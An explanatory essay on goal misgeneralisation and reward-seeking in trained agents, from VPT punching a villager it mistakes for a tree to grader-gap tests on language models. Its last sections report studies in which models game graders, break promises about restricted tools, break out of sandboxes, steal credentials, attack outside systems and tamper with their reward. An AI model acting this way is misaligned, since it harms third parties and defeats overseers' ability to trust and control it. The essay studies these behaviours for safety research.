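*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studied VPT, the Minecraft agent that learned to make a diamond pickaxe through behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. The agent starts nearly every game by going to the nearest tree and chopping logs. When a tree is directly in front of it, it often assigns the attack action a probability above 99.99%.

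Vision networks often rely on misleading cues, so Jucys and colleagues looked for something the agent might mistake for a tree. They placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs, with invisible barriers to stop it moving. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. In ordinary villages, the agent sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves but stopped after they ran away.

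Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, but the agent still seems to be trying to chop a tree and may simply have mistaken the villager for one. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin in plain view seems to be following a different goal. The distinction matters for the remedy, since better perception might keep the first agent from harming the villager but would not make the CoinRun agent pursue the coin.

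Either the starting policy or the reward could be responsible. The cloned policy had learned from human players, who begin by attacking tree trunks, which look like brown columns under green leaves. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for each of the first eight logs and did not penalise it for hitting a villager. The KL penalty, which discouraged the agent from moving away from the cloned policy, could also have preserved a confusion from cloning.

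The most useful comparison would be to test the cloned policy in the same scene before any reinforcement learning. If it attacked the villager as often as the finished agent, the reward could not have created the error, although a different reward might have removed it. If attacks became common only during reinforcement learning, researchers could retrain the same clone without the reward for logs, or with a penalty for harming villagers. They would also need to count attacks on real trees, because the finished agent may simply be better at reaching anything that looks like a tree. Some human players may attack villagers deliberately, so researchers should repeat the scene without the leaves. A randomly initialised agent would be little use as a control, since it barely learned to collect anything.

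Other tests suggest that the agent has a strong habit of chopping trees. In one, it started with an iron pickaxe in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth 20 times as much reward. It chose the tree on the first attempt and the diamond on the second. In another, the agent started with enough logs for a crafting table, but picked them up in its inventory, dropped them and went off to chop a tree. This happened on the first attempt, and then not again for more than 500 episodes. Jucys and colleagues treat these tests as anecdotes, and compare their study to a biology laboratory with a single rat. An agent trained with a different seed might not attack the villager at all.

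They also tried a quick fix, allowing the agent to attack only when its probability of doing so was at least 99%. The agent left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe. It then got stuck trying to dig through the grass, because the rule also blocked an action the agent needed.

### Does reward become the goal?

None of these agents appears to pursue the reward signal itself. They go to corners, keys and things that look like trees. This roughly matches Alex Turner's prediction in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens routines without becoming the agent's goal. Turner also proposes a test, which counts an agent as a "reward optimiser" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

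Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that coincides with reward. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things equally. Theorems that guarantee the agent will learn the reward-maximising policy do not prove otherwise, because they assume that it keeps trying every action. A real agent cannot do this, and may never discover that it could take control of its reward.

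Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that an agent that understands its situation and chooses the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that merely tries to complete the task, so training should favour it. The two would score equally only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden added that even small mismatches would give the reward-seeker an advantage if they were always present. Steve Byrnes took a middle position, saying that after a few early successes an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, so it won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

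Shaping affects how often Christiano's condition fails. When a progress bonus gives an agent more reward for pacing than for reaching the door, every episode favours policies that pursue reward over policies that pursue the task. Potential-based shaping gives pacing no such advantage over a whole episode. Besides preserving the best policy, it could therefore remove one source of pressure towards reward-seeking. This is an inference from the two arguments, and nobody seems to have tested it.

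The starting weights matter in this account too. A footnote in the essay suggests that training extends existing abstractions more easily than it builds new ones. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. By the same reasoning, a network that already recognises exit signs may learn to follow signs when the reward is for reaching doors.

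### The same best policy with a different goal

A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the door robot chooses between going forwards and turning back. Its score for going forwards is the sum of two weights, one for seeing the door ahead and one for seeing the sign ahead. A softmax turns this score into a probability. In training, the door and the sign are always in the same direction, so each update under the policy-gradient formula from an earlier section raises both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes.

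Suppose training stops when the weights add up to 4, which makes the robot choose correctly 98% of the time. The table shows what happens after training when the door is ahead of the robot and the sign is behind it, so the sign's weight counts against going forwards.

| Starting weights (door, sign) | Weights after training | Correct in training | Chooses the door over the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
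| 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 2, 0 | 3, 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 98% | 12% |

All three robots trained on the same reward and perform equally well on it. More training would not correct the third robot, because it would keep raising both weights together. The updates also shrink towards zero as the robot approaches 100%.

Shaping can have a similar effect even when it is potential-based. Suppose the robot can see the sign from anywhere in the office but the door only from the last five of its fifteen steps. With a sparse reward, the robot first learns about the steps just before the door, where it sees both. With a potential based on distance to the door, it gets useful feedback on all fifteen steps from the start of training, and on ten of them it sees only the sign. The sign's weight therefore gets about three times as many updates as the door's, even though the potential does not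 refer to the sign. With longer training, the robot with the sparse reward would eventually learn about the earlier steps too, so the gap between the two robots might narrow.

The invariance theorem does not rule this out, because going to the door and following the sign are both optimal policies in these training offices, and shaping can affect which one the robot learns. In an office with the sign on the wrong wall, the same potential would help, because each step towards the sign would immediately reduce the robot's reward. A dense reward may therefore make a wrong goal more likely when the training offices are all alike and less likely when they vary.

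### Goals left over from earlier training

Very few experiments vary the starting weights or the shaping and then test which goal the agent has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closest to doing this for starting weights. Its agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents for 3 million steps, each on one object. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of eight objects, which gave 96 agents. The reward was always 1 for reaching the object and -0.1 for every other step.

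Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes that the agents had never seen in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although training had never required them to choose between objects. Giving each object a single score for each agent predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

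Agents kept valuing features of their first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked those features. If the objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new features. Brown and Young explain this with a model much like the one above, in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises that sum to a fixed level.

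In a simplified version, the fixed level is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A red ring is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to ring. The agent now values the red ring at 2 and the red cross at 2.5, and would pick the cross about 62% of the time, even though it was last trained on the ring. An agent trained only on the red ring would value ring at 1 instead of 0.5.

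The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. Accuracy fell to 77.3% when the model ignored the first stage of training, but only to 87.1% when it included both stages and ignored their order, so what an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order. Each agent had only one seed, and all used the same type of network.

What an agent pursues also depends on the network's tendencies. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in another maze test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that two networks will resolve an ambiguity the same way.

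There seems to be no matching experiment for shaping. CoinRun would suit one. Researchers could train some agents with a potential based on distance to the coin and others with a potential based on distance to the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is always at the end, the two potentials are nearly identical and can't teach agents different goals. Putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels would make the potentials differ in those levels without changing the best policy. Researchers could then move the coin in every test level and compare both groups with unshaped agents to see whether shaping had changed the goal. Starting half of each group from a policy cloned from players who always run right would also test pre-initialisation.

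### When a language model follows the grader

Because language models start reinforcement learning with knowledge about rewards, the training could strengthen a tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers, teaching the first that graders reward a certain style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style, and teaching the second the reverse. If the first copy used that style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points.

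The two authorities have to conflict, since a model that had learned only that graders like the style might use it because it assumed users liked it too, or because the articles had brought it to mind.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. The model's honesty also came to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool but then could not finish without it. Its belief about the grader strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept the promise, but made little difference for the early checkpoint.

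To check the method, they also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The test does not show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments known to be vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulated security evaluations, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The checkpoint it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would have increased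 its reward.

This counts somewhat against the prediction that agents will not primarily value reward, at least for models that start out knowing what a grader is. It fits the essay's account of the mechanism better, because the training repeatedly rewarded attempts to satisfy a grader by any means. The comparison with the starting checkpoint shows that the additional training produced the attacks, but it cannot by itself separate the effect of successful cheating from the effect of so much reinforcement learning. An equally long run from the same checkpoint, in environments without the loopholes, would separate them. Qi and colleagues think it plausible that reward hacking in training contributes to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

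The wording of the training prompts can change what a model learns from the same behaviour. In "inoculation prompting", the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that a model which cheats is following an instruction. A post about the technique on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites two related results from 2025. Tan and co-workers found that the technique can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Azarbal and co-workers found that using it during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking. The likely reason is that the reward strengthens obedience when the model was asked to cheat, but something worse when it cheated against the user's wishes. However, Anthropic found it hard to predict which prompts would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

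What a model learns before reinforcement learning can also change its disposition. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack but did not demonstrate it. The models then reward hacked more or less often, depending on the documents. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. A direct follow-up experiment on pre-initialisation would be to train models on different documents, then train them all on the same hackable tasks and give them the grader-gap test.
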